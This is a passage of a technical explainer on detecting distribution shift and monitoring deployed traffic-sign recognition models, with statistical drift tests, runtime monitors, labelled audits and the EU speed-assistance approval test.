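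The developer first chooses a score for how strange an image is. For a labelled image, this can be one minus the classifier's score for the correct label. Without a label, it can be the distance from the image's embedding to its nearest neighbour in the reference set. The p-value of a new image is roughly the share of images that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. As long as nothing changes, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. When stranger images arrive, low p-values become more common.

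The developer then places imaginary bets on the next p-value. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the stake by 1 + ε × (p − 0.5) after each image, where ε is −1 for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1 and a starting stake of 1, the stake becomes 1.48 after a p-value of 0.02, 2.07 after a second of 0.10 and 1.86 after a third of 0.60.

If nothing has changed, the factors average 1, so nobody can expect to gain from these bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. Without a change, the evidence therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whether the developer checks it once a year or after every image. If 6% of unchanged streams reached 20, someone who started with 1 and stopped betting at 20 would average at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, which is impossible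 in a fair game.

The size of the bets determines how quickly the evidence grows. Suppose one sign in ten has a new design and gets a p-value near zero, while the p-values of the others are evenly spread. With ε = −1, the gains on new signs and the losses on old ones almost cancel out. With ε = −0.5, the evidence grows by about 1.3% per sign and reaches 20 after about 235 signs. The developer doesn't know the best bet in advance, so Prinster and colleagues spread the stake over several betting strategies.

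During a long quiet period, the stake can also shrink and then take a long time to recover after a change. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoids this by, in effect, starting a new bet at every image and adding up the stakes. It no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it does control the average run length, which is the average number of images before the first false alarm. With an alarm threshold of 20,000, that average is at least 20,000 images.

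Repeated frames of the same sign break exchangeability, so each physical sign should enter the stream only once. Seasonal changes also break it, so a stream that runs from summer into winter can trigger an alarm over a harmless change.

### Tracking errors against a stated tolerance

A *harmful shift* raises the rate of errors that matter for safety. Podkopaev and Ramdas test for this directly by comparing the model's error rate in the field with its error rate before release. The developer states in advance how large an increase it will tolerate. It then calculates an upper bound U on the earlier error rate and a lower bound L_t on the average error rate in the field so far, and raises an alarm when

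L_t > U + tolerance.

For example, suppose the model misread 20 of 1,000 labelled signs before release. Its measured error rate is 2%, with an upper bound of about 3.1% from an exact binomial calculation. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the developer raises an alarm once the lower bound on the error rate in the field exceeds 4.1%. That lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with a stated probability. If the upper bound and the confidence sequence each have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

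The bounds depend heavily on the formula used to calculate them. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that works for any error rate, would put U at 6.3% in this example. With this formula, bringing U down to 2.5% would take about 74,000 labelled signs. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that become tighter when individual results vary little, as happens when the model reads almost every sign correctly.

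The developer can also give dangerous errors more weight. For example, it might assign a loss of 1 when the displayed speed limit is too high, 0.2 when it is too low and 0 when it is correct, and then track the average loss. The method works with any loss that has a fixed maximum.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments show that people can misjudge which changes do harm. They altered handwritten digits in several ways and tolerated a rise of up to 10 percentage points in the classifier's error rate. Only moving the digit within the picture, which looks harmless to a person, consistently raised the error rate by more than that. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to CIFAR-10 pictures and measured how often a set of candidate labels contained the right one. Only the thickest fog consistently lowered that share by more than the 5 points they tolerated.

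The method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a later increase. Suppose the rate is 2% for 24 months and then jumps to 6%. The average takes eight months to reach 3%, even if the developer knows about every error. The developer can avoid this delay by starting a new test every month and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This again replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with an average run length. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay is shorter when a change increases the average loss more.

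Prinster and colleagues compared martingales with risk tracking on three tabular datasets on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. After a harmful change in the relationship between inputs and labels, their martingale needed 116 to 190 observations on average to raise an alarm, while risk tracking needed 537 to 803. But a martingale responds to any unusual pattern in the scores, while risk tracking responds only to a higher loss. A carmaker that can tolerate small changes may prefer risk tracking, despite the delay, because its alarms are more relevant to safety.

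### Adjusting for changes that the model can handle

*WATCH* is designed to keep the speed of martingales while raising fewer alarms about harmless shifts. It runs one martingale on the images alone and another on scores that use the correct labels. When the image martingale detects a shift, the method starts reweighting the reference data to match the new images. For example, if night images have become twice as common relative to the rest, each night image in the reference set counts twice as much. The labelled martingale raises an alarm only if the results remain surprising after this adjustment.

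The two martingales also help identify the cause. If both detect a change, the images have probably changed too much for reweighting to help. If only the labelled one does, the correct answers for similar images have probably changed.

In tests with brightened CIFAR-10 pictures, a standard martingale raised an alarm even when the change was slight and more than half of the pictures were unaltered. *WATCH* raised no alarm in that case or at a medium level of brightness, with 40% of the pictures unaltered, but it did at the highest level, with 30% unaltered. These results are averages over only five runs.

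*WATCH* may raise no alarm even when drivers get the wrong speed limits, because it evaluates sets of possible labels and can keep the right label in a set by making the set larger. A set containing both 30 and 80 counts as correct if the sign shows 30, but the car has to display one number. The theory also assumes that the next observation doesn't depend on the order of the earlier ones. Consecutive signs on one drive violate this assumption, because the latest sign is the best guide to the road and weather at the next.

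### Delays and false alarms in a trial with text classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested sequential monitoring on four classifiers that flag harmful text, such as prompts to a chatbot. None of them processes images, so the detection delays don't carry over to road signs. The trial is more useful as a warning about setting alarm thresholds.

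Each of the 800 runs used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 altered ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts that mix languages. A KS test compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Leong set each threshold so that about 97% of 50 streams without a change stayed below it.

All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm, but only 694 (86.8%) did so after the change and without a false alarm on a matching unchanged stream. The average delay in these runs was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 scores and 45.6 with a window of 200. Delays ranged from 23.5 to 93.9 prompts depending on the combination of classifier and alteration. The altered prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so the trial measured how fast the monitor detected a new mix of prompts, not whether accuracy had fallen.

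The monitor raised a false alarm on between 2.0% and 9.5% of the unchanged streams, depending on the classifier, and each stream was only 500 prompts long. A fleet of cars can pass 500 signs within minutes, so the same thresholds would produce frequent false alarms. In another test with one classifier, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from five sources instead of one. Recalibrating on the mixed prompts reduced it to 2.6%. A carmaker that calibrates a monitor only on German motorways should expect a similar rise in false alarms when its cars drive through Polish towns.

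Leong also simulated streams in which only a small share of prompts changed. The KS monitor detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when the share reached 20%. CUSUM did so at 4%, although it took about 930 prompts to raise the alarm. But CUSUM's false alarm rate was 6.6% in one run of the mixed-source experiment and close to 100% in the other. Leong does not claim that CUSUM is robust on such data.

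### Estimating errors when the mix of signs changes

Labels from the field are expensive, so it would help to estimate the new error rate from the model's readings alone. This is possible for pure label shift, where only the proportions of sign types change. Such a change can have a large effect on accuracy for speed limit signs, although Ackerman and colleagues, in their later paper, don't count it as drift because it would not normally affect accuracy.

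Suppose a model reads 90% of "20" signs correctly and calls the other 10% "30". It also calls 2% of "30" signs "20". These rates form its confusion matrix, which the developer measured on labelled signs before release. If p is the true share of "20" signs and q is the share of readings that are "20", then

q = 0.90p + 0.02(1 − p), so p = (q − 0.02) / 0.88.

The share of "20" signs used to be 10%. After a change like the one in Wales, 55% of the readings are "20", and the formula gives a true share of 0.53 / 0.88, or about 60%. The developer can then multiply each share by its known error rate to calculate the errors.

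| Share of all signs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True "20" signs | 10% | 60% |
| Signs read as "20" | 10.8% | 55% |
| "20" signs read as "30" | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| "30" signs read as "20" | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| All misread signs | 2.8% | 6.8% |

The model recognizes each type of sign exactly as well as before, but the total error rate is about 2.4 times as high, and the dangerous error, showing a limit that is too high, is six times as common. With a loss of 1 for a limit that is too high and 0.2 for one that is too low, the average loss rises from 0.014 to 0.062.

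For more than two types, the developer puts the shares into vectors and solves q = Cp, where C is the confusion matrix. If C is invertible, the solution is p = C⁻¹q, but this estimate can still be too imprecise to be useful. With 1,000 independent signs, the 95% margin of error for the true share in the example is about 3.5 percentage points. If the model read only 50% of "20" signs correctly and called 40% of "30" signs "20", the divisor would be 0.10 instead of 0.88, and the margin would grow to about 31 points.

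The new proportions can also improve readings of unclear signs without retraining. The developer multiplies each class score by the ratio of the new share to the old one, then rescales the scores so they add up to one. Suppose a blurred sign gets 0.3 for "20" and 0.7 for "30". The ratios are about 6 and 0.44, so the corrected score for "20" is about 0.85. This works only if the original scores were accurate probabilities for the old mix of signs.

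### When a redesigned sign breaks the correction

The correction assumes that each sign type looks the same in the old and new data, which *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) writes as p_s(x|y) = p_t(x|y). A redesign violates this assumption. Suppose "20" signs still make up 60% of all signs, but the authority has introduced a new typeface, and the model now reads only 60% of "20" signs correctly. The share of "20" readings falls to 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 36.8%.

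A developer who applies the old formula estimates the true share at about 40% and the error rate at 5.2%, but the actual error rate is 24.8%. Both estimates look plausible, so the developer can't tell from them that the method has failed. The error rate was 6.8% before the redesign, so it even appears to have fallen.

A small labelled sample can expose the problem. If people label 100 recent road images of "20" signs and the model reads about 60 of them correctly, the old figure of 90% is clearly out of date. The developer can then measure a new confusion matrix, but labels from the field also allow it to estimate the error rate more directly.

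The correction also fails when a new class appears. If 5% of the signs are of a type that the model has no label for, and it reads all of them as "20", the formula counts them as "20" signs. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) studies how to estimate the share of a new class from unlabelled data. The basic idea is to attribute to the new class the part of the data that no mix of the known classes can explain. This gets harder the more the new sign resembles a known one, and it still requires the known signs to look the same as before.

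### Estimating accuracy from confidence or disagreement

A simpler estimate uses the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of its readings with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. An average confidence of 0.97 then implies an error rate of 3%. But a model calibrated on the training data may not stay calibrated after a shift, and the developer can't check this in the field without labels.

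New sign types can make the estimated error rate far too low. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.98 on 950 familiar signs and is right 98% of the time. It also assigns familiar labels to 50 signs of a new type, with a confidence of 0.95. The average confidence over all 1,000 signs is 0.9785, which implies an error rate of about 2.2%. The true rate is 6.9%, because all 50 labels for the new signs are wrong. Classifiers often assign a known class to such objects with high confidence, though *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) argues that they should express uncertainty instead.

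Confidence is more useful as a signal of change than as an estimate of accuracy. In Ackerman and colleagues' later experiments with missing classes, average confidence sometimes fell and sometimes rose. A two-sided test can detect a change in either direction, but a developer who used confidence to estimate accuracy would interpret the rise as an improvement.

Disagreement between two models also gives a lower limit on their errors. If two models label a sign differently, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 4% of signs, their error rates must add up to at least 4%, so the worse model is wrong on at least 2%. This lower limit holds under any shift, but disagreement can't give an upper limit, because both models may make the same mistake. For example, two models trained without a cycle road sign may both label it a pedestrian zone every time, so they are always wrong but never disagree.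 Training the second model on different data, or choosing a larger model of another design, makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

A few true labels can correct for this. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, label many images with a second model and have people label a few more. Suppose the car's model disagrees with the second model on 3% of 15,000 signs. On another 1,000 signs with human labels, the two models disagree on 2.8%, but the car's model is wrong on 4%. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by 1.2 points, and the corrected estimate is 3% + 1.2% = 4.2%. The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, as long as people label a random sample.

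In an experiment with increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. The true average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 600, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the labelled pictures raised one at step 800, only 40 steps later, while a monitor without true labels never did. The team allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a fleet, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

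### How many labels an audit needs

In a labelled audit, people label a random sample of recent signs without seeing the model's readings, and the developer counts the model's errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors among n independent signs is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives the largest error rate compatible with finding no errors, at 95% confidence. That rate is close to 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3.

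An audit with no errors among 3,000 signs therefore shows that the error rate is below about 0.1%. A recogniser that misreads 2% of all signs can't pass such an audit, but the developer can limit the count to a dangerous type of error, such as a displayed limit that is at least 20 km/h too high. If the audit finds one such error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 4,700 signs to support the same claim.

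A good model can also fail by chance. If the true rate of dangerous errors is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the chance of finding none among 3,000 signs is only 22%. At a true rate of 0.01%, it is 74%. A developer who wants to be reasonably sure of passing therefore needs a sample larger than 3,000 or a model far better than the target.

Detecting a large increase takes far fewer labels. In the example with "20" and "30" signs, the error rate rose from 2.8% to 6.8%. Among 300 labelled signs, the developer would expect about 8 errors before the change and 20 after it. An alarm set at 14 or more errors would have less than a 5% chance of going off if the error rate had not changed, and about a 95% chance of detecting the increase. If the developer repeats the audit every month, false alarms accumulate as they do with two-sample tests. The developer can prevent this by adding each month's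 labels to a confidence sequence, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

As in two-sample tests, n is the number of independent signs, not frames. If a model reads 30 frames of each of 100 signs correctly, n is 100 and the upper bound on its error rate is still about 3%.

A random audit provides little information about rare signs, so they need their own sample. If 60 of the 3,000 signs are electronic and the model reads them all correctly, the same formula still gives an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate for electronic signs. A newly introduced sign with a share of 0.1% would appear about three times, and three correct readings are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. A random sample would need about 300,000 signs to include about 300 of the new sign.

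The developer can find rare signs by getting a list of their locations from the road authority and collecting images from all cars that pass them, whatever the cars' models reported. This is safer than searching the fleet's data for images that the model has labelled as that type, because such a search leaves out every sign that the model has mistaken for something else, which are errors the audit should count. To include the results for rare signs in an overall error rate, the developer weights them by each type's share of the signs on the road.

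An audit can't be more accurate than its labels. Human testers misread an average of 1.16% of the GTSRB test images, more than ten times the 0.1% that an audit of 3,000 signs is supposed to establish. Annotators should therefore see the whole approach to a sign, including the sharpest frame, and a second person should check every sign where the first annotator's label differs from the model's. A second person also needs to label a random sample of the signs where the two labels match, because the annotator and the model may have misread a sign in the same way.

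## Monitors that run inside the vehicle

Tests on fleet data take weeks or months, but a driver who passes a misread sign gets the wrong speed limit at once. A *runtime monitor* is a component in the vehicle that estimates whether the recogniser's output is reliable, either for each image or over a short window. It has no access to the correct answer, so it uses indirect evidence. It can check the classifier's confidence, how closely the image resembles the training data, whether successive frames and the map agree with the reading, and whether the camera works properly. If these checks cast doubt on the reading, the car can hide the speed limit or wait for more images. An automated vehicle can also slow down and hand control to the driver.

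### Confidence and ensembles

The cheapest check uses the class scores that the classifier computes anyway. The monitor can compare the highest score with a threshold, or it can compute the entropy of all the scores,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the score of class i. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises as the scores spread out. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 give about 0.10, and three equal scores give 1.10. The monitor rejects the reading if the entropy is above a chosen limit.

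This check fails when a single network gives a high score to a picture unlike anything in its training data. An ensemble, which averages the scores of several networks trained from different random starting weights, reduces the problem. The networks' scores tend to be similar for familiar signs and to differ for unfamiliar ones, which raises the entropy of the average. But running five networks on every image takes five times the computing power of running one. Meding, Bodin and colleagues avoid this in *You can have your ensemble and run it too* by running one network per frame in rotation and averaging the scores over the frames.

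The experiments used real European road images, with a test set of about 30,000 signs, each in a sequence of 11 frames. The rotating ensemble of five networks classified 97.60% of the sequences correctly, compared with 97.34% for a single network. The test also included real signs that the networks had no label for, such as destination signs. With an entropy threshold, the rotating ensemble flagged 92.2% of these, and 85.2% of its flags were correct.

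These results would be worse on most roads. The published figures imply that about a third of the test signs had no label and that the monitor flagged about 8% of the familiar signs. If only 1% of the signs on a road were new, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The team also chose the threshold using half of the sequences, which contained the same sorts of unlisted sign as the other half, whereas a developer can't tune a threshold on signs that don't exist yet.

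The ensemble's advantage almost disappeared after temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. A single scaled network flagged 90.6% of the unlisted signs, and 85.6% of its flags were correct. The best entropy threshold ranged from 0.71 to 1.61 across the models, so the developer has to set it again for every release.

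### A second network as a check

The monitor can also compare the labels from two networks and reject the reading if they differ. A team at the University of Siegen turned to this approach after its 2024 study, in which Hossain and colleagues made a detector more robust by retraining it on simulated night, rain and fog. The team later acknowledged that such retraining covers only the conditions a developer has thought of.

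In *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues, 2025), a fast detector finds and classifies the sign, and a small second network classifies the cropped image of it. If the labels differ, the system enters a safe state and stays there until it receives a reset signal. Both networks were trained on the same simulated images of seven signs. The team tested them on 600 further simulated images with altered sign shapes, altered daylight or added noise.

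According to the abstract, the system improved detection accuracy by "more than 90%", but accuracy on the 600 images rose by only about 16 percentage points, from 81.33% for the detector alone to 97.16% for the combination. Most of that gain came from a better classifier, since the second network alone reached 95.16%.

The closest match to the claim is a 98.21% reduction in what the paper calls hazardous oversights. On its own, the detector misread 112 signs, while both networks failed on only two. This calculation counts every disagreement as a success, although an alarm doesn't give the car the correct speed limit. The system also raised an alarm on 15 signs that the detector had read correctly. Altogether, 120 of the 600 signs, or one in five, would have put the car into the safe state. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, because 105 detector errors raised an alarm and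 two did not, which accounts for only 107 of the 112.

The comparison can miss two kinds of error. If the detector finds no sign, the system moves on to the next image, so a missed sign never raises an alarm. And because both networks learned from the same pictures, they may give a new sign the same wrong label.

### Estimating risk from viewing conditions

An uncertainty wrapper estimates how often the classifier errs in conditions like the current ones. The Fraunhofer institute IESE developed the idea. The wrapper leaves the classifier unchanged and uses information about the situation, such as rain or vehicle speed. *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, states that the first paper on wrappers, from 2019, explained the concept with German traffic signs but reported no experiments. The 2019 paper used the Wilson interval, a standard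 way to calculate bounds on a proportion.

Suppose the classifier read 980 of 1,000 test signs correctly in dry daylight and 90 of 100 in rain at night. The 95% lower bounds on its accuracy are 97.1% and 84.0%. The wrapper would therefore output an error probability of at most 2.9% for a sign in dry daylight and at most 16% for one in rain at night. The second figure is higher partly because the classifier makes errors more often in rain at night and partly because the test included only 100 such signs.

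Fraunhofer IESE has also developed a version that estimates the uncertainty of a combined reading from successive frames. To get this estimate, a developer can take whole test sequences in which, say, five successive readings agreed and count how often the agreed answer was wrong. Multiplying the error rates of single frames would not work, because errors on frames of the same sign are not independent.

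A wrapper's bound on the error probability holds when the signs in a group resemble the test signs. A sign type introduced after the test still falls into the "dry daylight" group on a sunny day, so the wrapper gives it an error probability of at most 2.9% even if the classifier always misreads it. Aslansefat and colleagues also criticise the wrapper papers for not specifying what the car should do with the result.

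Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a network to estimate the risk from the picture itself. They took 4,110 GTSRB images of seven speed limit signs and applied five levels of haze and five levels of blur, including none. This gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images. For each combination, they measured the accuracy of an existing sign classifier and assigned a response:

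| Classifier accuracy | Combinations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 15 | Normal driving |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limited top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | End of automated driving |

The monitor assigned single images to these three levels and was right for 92% of the test images. Labeling every image as normal driving would have scored 60%. The team divided the altered copies at random between training and test sets, so nearly every test image had other copies of the same photograph in the training set. This overlap may have raised the score.

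Each label describes a level of haze and blur, not an individual reading, so the 92% is also not the share of misread signs that the monitor catches. If the classifier is right on 72% of images at some level, the monitor should label every image at that level normal, including the 28% that the classifier misreads. The team chose the 70% limit only for its example, and a real system would need a stricter one. The team warns that too many false alarms could lead people to ignore the monitor or switch it off, and suggests waiting for several high-risk images before giving a warning.

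### Distance from the training data

A monitor can also measure how far new images are from the training images of the class that the classifier assigned them. SafeML II, by Aslansefat and colleagues, does this with pixel values. Before release, it stores their distribution for each class, separately for red, green and blue, as empirical cumulative distribution functions (ECDFs), the curves that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares.

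On the road, SafeML II collects a buffer of images and groups them by predicted class. It then calculates the distance between their ECDFs and the stored ones. One of its five measures, the Wasserstein distance, is roughly the area between the two curves. The method resamples the data 1,000 times to get a p-value for each distance and discards distances that could easily be due to chance. It turns the remaining distances into a confidence level, with three possible outcomes:

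- If the confidence is high enough, the car accepts the reading and stores a report.
- If it is slightly too low, the car collects more images or consults another source, such as a map.
- If it is far too low, the car asks the driver or a remote operator to decide.

The SafeML II tests used GTSRB, a buffer of 15 images, and a classifier that was right on 97.97% of the test images. For the 60 km/h sign, the classifier read 435 of 450 test images correctly. The misread images differed most from the correct ones in the middle of the picture, where the digits are. SafeML II also estimated the classifier's accuracy on five safety-critical sign types from the distances. The Wasserstein distance gave the best estimate for most of them, but for the yield sign the Wilson bound used in wrappers came closer.

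Like any test on GTSRB alone, this experiment provides little evidence about change over time. The 450 images also show only 15 physical signs, with 30 frames of each, so all 15 errors could have come from a single sign.

Filling the buffer is also a practical problem. At 25 images a second, a car can collect 15 images of one sign in 0.6 seconds, but they will all share that sign's dirt and lighting. Waiting for 15 different 60 km/h signs could take days. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that the method may respond too slowly to a sudden change. They also assume the driver has enough time to decide, and leave the study of reaction times to future work. At one point in the paper, they mistakenly accept readings when the distance is above the threshold, although a large distance means low confidence.

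SafeML II may catch errors that confidence checks miss, because its distances don't depend on the classifier's scores. If the classifier confidently labels a new cycle road sign as a pedestrian zone sign, the monitor compares the picture with stored pedestrian zone signs and may find a large distance. But pixel distances also grow when the detector places its crop slightly differently, so the team plans to compare values from the network's middle layers instead.

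### Agreement across frames

If a sign's label keeps changing as the car approaches, at least some of the readings are wrong. A monitor can use the tracker to collect the labels given to one physical sign and output the most common one, or no label if they vary too much. However, the monitor may settle on a wrong label too early.

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested such smoothing on a small embedded computer board that costs about $400. Their system, Edge-TSR, runs its networks on every third frame and keeps the last five labels for each sign. When one label appears at least three times with an average confidence above 0.6, the system locks it. Another label can replace the locked one only if it appears at least three times with an average confidence more than 0.05 higher.

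On a night-time video of dense traffic in an Indian city, voting and locking together raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%, with missed signs counted as errors. Voting alone raised it to only 65.17%. A sign's label changed from one observation to the next 2.23% of the time with voting alone and 0.69% of the time with both.

On a separate video of unfamiliar signs, accuracy was only 37.05%. Some were known types in unusual shapes or materials, and others were signs the model had no label for. The detector still found many of them, but the classifier often mislabeled them with high confidence, which Mishra and colleagues identify as the main failure on unfamiliar signs. The accuracy figure doesn't separate wrong labels that the system locked from those that kept changing.

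The replacement rule is meant to release wrong labels, but as published it can never release a label locked with an average confidence of 0.95 or higher. A new label's average must be more than 0.05 higher than the locked label's, and confidence can't exceed 1. The system also ignores "unknown" readings once it has locked a label. If a sign looks familiar from far away but strange close up, the close-up images have no effect, even though they are the best ones.

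Mishra and colleagues point out that a system can be consistent while always giving the same wrong label. A safer design would count the "unknown" readings after locking onto a label and withdraw the label if they dominate the closest frames. Smoothing also takes time. At 71 km/h, the test car travelled about four metres between classified frames, so a sign that came into view late could pass before the system had enough readings.

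### Camera health

A camera health check looks for faults in the image itself. It can measure average brightness and sharpness, or look for pixels that stay black while the scene moves. It might output a request to clean the windscreen or a signal to switch off sign recognition.

Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, added 13 types of simulated camera fault, in 103 variants, to sign images from Germany, Belgium and Italy. Combining three frames made the classifiers much more robust. On GTSRB, the best three-frame classifiers stayed at 100% accuracy under six types of fault, including blur, dirt and condensation. Broken lenses, ice, noise and extreme brightness still caused errors.

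The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because the team merged GTSRB's 43 sign types into eight broad categories, so many confusions between similar signs didn't count as errors. A car also needs a separate check on the camera's condition. If combining frames hides the effect of dirt, nobody learns that the camera is getting worse until the readings fail too. Atif and colleagues propose a detector for faulty frames but had not yet built one.

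Slow wear is hard to detect if the monitor compares today's images with last week's, because a windscreen wears very little in a week. The monitor should instead compare new images with ones taken in similar light when the camera was installed. It may still mistake fog outside the car for a dirty lens. Comparing images from the same car over several days would help, because fog clears and dirt often stays.

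### When the camera and the map disagree

The car can look up the speed limit for its position and compare it with the camera's reading. A match makes both more credible. A conflict can have many causes, including a misread sign, a new sign, temporary roadworks, a satellite positioning error or a sign meant for another lane.

The developer's rule for choosing between the two sources can be sensible at first and become wrong as the map ages. Suppose the map gives 30 mph and the camera reads 20. When the developer set the rule, 1% of the map's 30 mph entries were out of date, and half of those should have been 20. The camera reads 98% of "20" signs correctly and misreads 1% of "30" signs as "20". (All these figures are illustrative.) The two possibilities then have these weights:

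- The limit is 20: 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.0049
- The limit is 30: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

The map has a 67% chance of being right, so the car shows 30. Now suppose a change like the one in Wales means that 40% of the map's 30 mph entries should be 20. The weights become 0.392 and 0.006, so the camera has an over 98% chance of being right. But the car still assumes that only 1% of the entries are wrong, so it continues to show 30 even though the camera works as well as before.

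Low confidence makes this worse because SafeML II may consult a map when its confidence is slightly too low, which can easily happen when a sign has been redesigned. The map is also more likely to be out of date on roads with redesigned signs. The developer can reduce the risk by dating each map entry and giving old entries less weight, especially after a known change in the law.

Agreement between the map and the car's software doesn't prove that the speed limit is right either. If the mapmaker updates its map from the same fleet's camera readings, the map will repeat the camera's errors. If the map and the software both still apply the old Slovak junction rule after it expires, they will agree on the wrong limit.

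### Why a new sign can pass every check

Suppose a Slovak car approaches one of the new cycle road signs on a sunny day, and its classifier labels the sign a pedestrian zone with 0.97 confidence in every frame. The table shows what each monitor would probably do.

| Check | Evidence | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A score of 0.97 | Accepts the label |
| Ensemble or second network | Networks trained on the same images | Accepts the label if they make the same mistake |
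| Viewing conditions | A bright, sharp picture | Accepts the label |
| Agreement across frames | The same label every time | Accepts and locks the label |
| Camera health | No fault | Accepts the label |
| Distance from training data | An unfamiliar symbol | Rejects the label if the difference is large enough |
| Map | The entry for the street | Rejects the label if the map shows no pedestrian zone |

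Most of these checks measure image quality or the stability of the answer, and both are excellent in this case. Meding and colleagues' ensemble caught most of the unlisted signs, but many destination signs look quite different from speed limit or warning signs. A new sign that differs from an old one by a single symbol would probably be harder to catch.

Distance and map checks offer the best chance of catching a new sign because they use information beyond the classifier's scores. They can still fail if the symbol is small or the map has no information on pedestrian zones. If a new sign has already been announced in law, the developer can do better by adding its official design to the monitor as a known gap, so that the car rejects anything resembling it until the next release.

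### What artificial changes leave untested

Most of these experiments used artificial blur, haze, noise or faults, or simulated weather, which give developers exact control over the test conditions. When Vardal and colleagues add haze to a photograph of a 60 sign, the correct label is still 60, and only the haze can explain a drop in accuracy. The Siegen team says that no collections of real driving images with drift are available, and that recording its own would be expensive and risky. Testing a monitor on real lens damage would also require breaking many lenses.

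Haze in the Vardal experiment covers the whole picture evenly, whereas a real sign may have faded digits, a dirty corner and a new typeface at once. Artificial changes also rarely include new sign types or the flicker of electronic signs. A monitor trained on blur may learn to recognise only blur.

Even tests on real images can mislead if someone has selected the images. Mishra and colleagues tested three earlier recognition systems on selected still images and then on the full videos the images came from. The videos showed the same roads through the same camera, but also included frames with severe glare and motion blur that the dataset's makers had left out of the selected set. The systems' detection scores were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the videos. The performance of monitors tuned on selected images may drop by a similar amount.

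None of these studies tested a monitor on signs recorded years after the training data. To do so, a developer could freeze a model trained on images up to 2020 and run it with its monitor on labelled images from each later year. The developer should report both the share of wrong readings that the monitor flags and the share of correct readings that it flags. The test would need only existing technology, including old models, along with dated images and reliable labels.

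### What the fleet can learn from monitor logs

It is rarely possible to identify the cause of an alarm from that alarm alone, but comparing alarms from many cars can help identify it. For each sign, the car can log the time and place, the software and camera versions, the highest class scores, the map's speed limit and the result of each check. These logs take up far less space than images. SafeML II likewise stores its confidence reports to help improve the system later.

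The developer can then sort the logs by place and by car. Suppose the camera and map normally disagree at 2% of signs. If 50 cars pass a sign in a week and 40 report a conflict, the sign has probably changed or the map entry is wrong. If one car reports conflicts at half the signs it passes, while other cars read the same signs without trouble, the likely cause is its camera or windscreen. If conflicts rise in all cars with a new software version, the developer should check that version first. The developer can also plot the weekly share of alarms on a CUSUM chart to detect slow changes.

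The logs need to include sign readings that raised no alarm. Otherwise the developer can't calculate the share of readings that fail a check, and confident errors on new signs go unrecorded. When these readings are logged, a new sign may show up as a sudden rise in reports of an existing class, for example when cars report pedestrian zones at 200 places that had none a month earlier.

To measure how many errors the monitor misses, people have to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged signs. Suppose the monitor flags 500 of 10,000 signs. The samples show that 30% of the flagged readings and 1% of the unflagged ones are wrong, which implies 150 errors among the flagged signs and 95 among the others. The monitor then catches about 61% of all errors, and a developer who labelled only the flagged signs would not find the other 39%.

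## What road tests and incidents show about deployed sign recognition

A carmaker can estimate its fleet's errors from logs and labelled samples. Outsiders can't see those logs, so they have to test cars on the road or study the incidents that regulators investigate. In June 2026, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research published results for three cars with intelligent speed assistance (ISA). All three displayed the correct speed limit over more than 90% of the distance, the measure that EU approval depends on, but the worst was wrong at about one in four changes of limit.

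### The EU approval test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the tests that an ISA system must pass before sale. The main one is a 400 km drive on public roads in the EU. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The score is

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%,

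where d_total is the distance that counts towards the test and d_correct is the part of it over which the car has the right limit. To pass, the car needs at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road.

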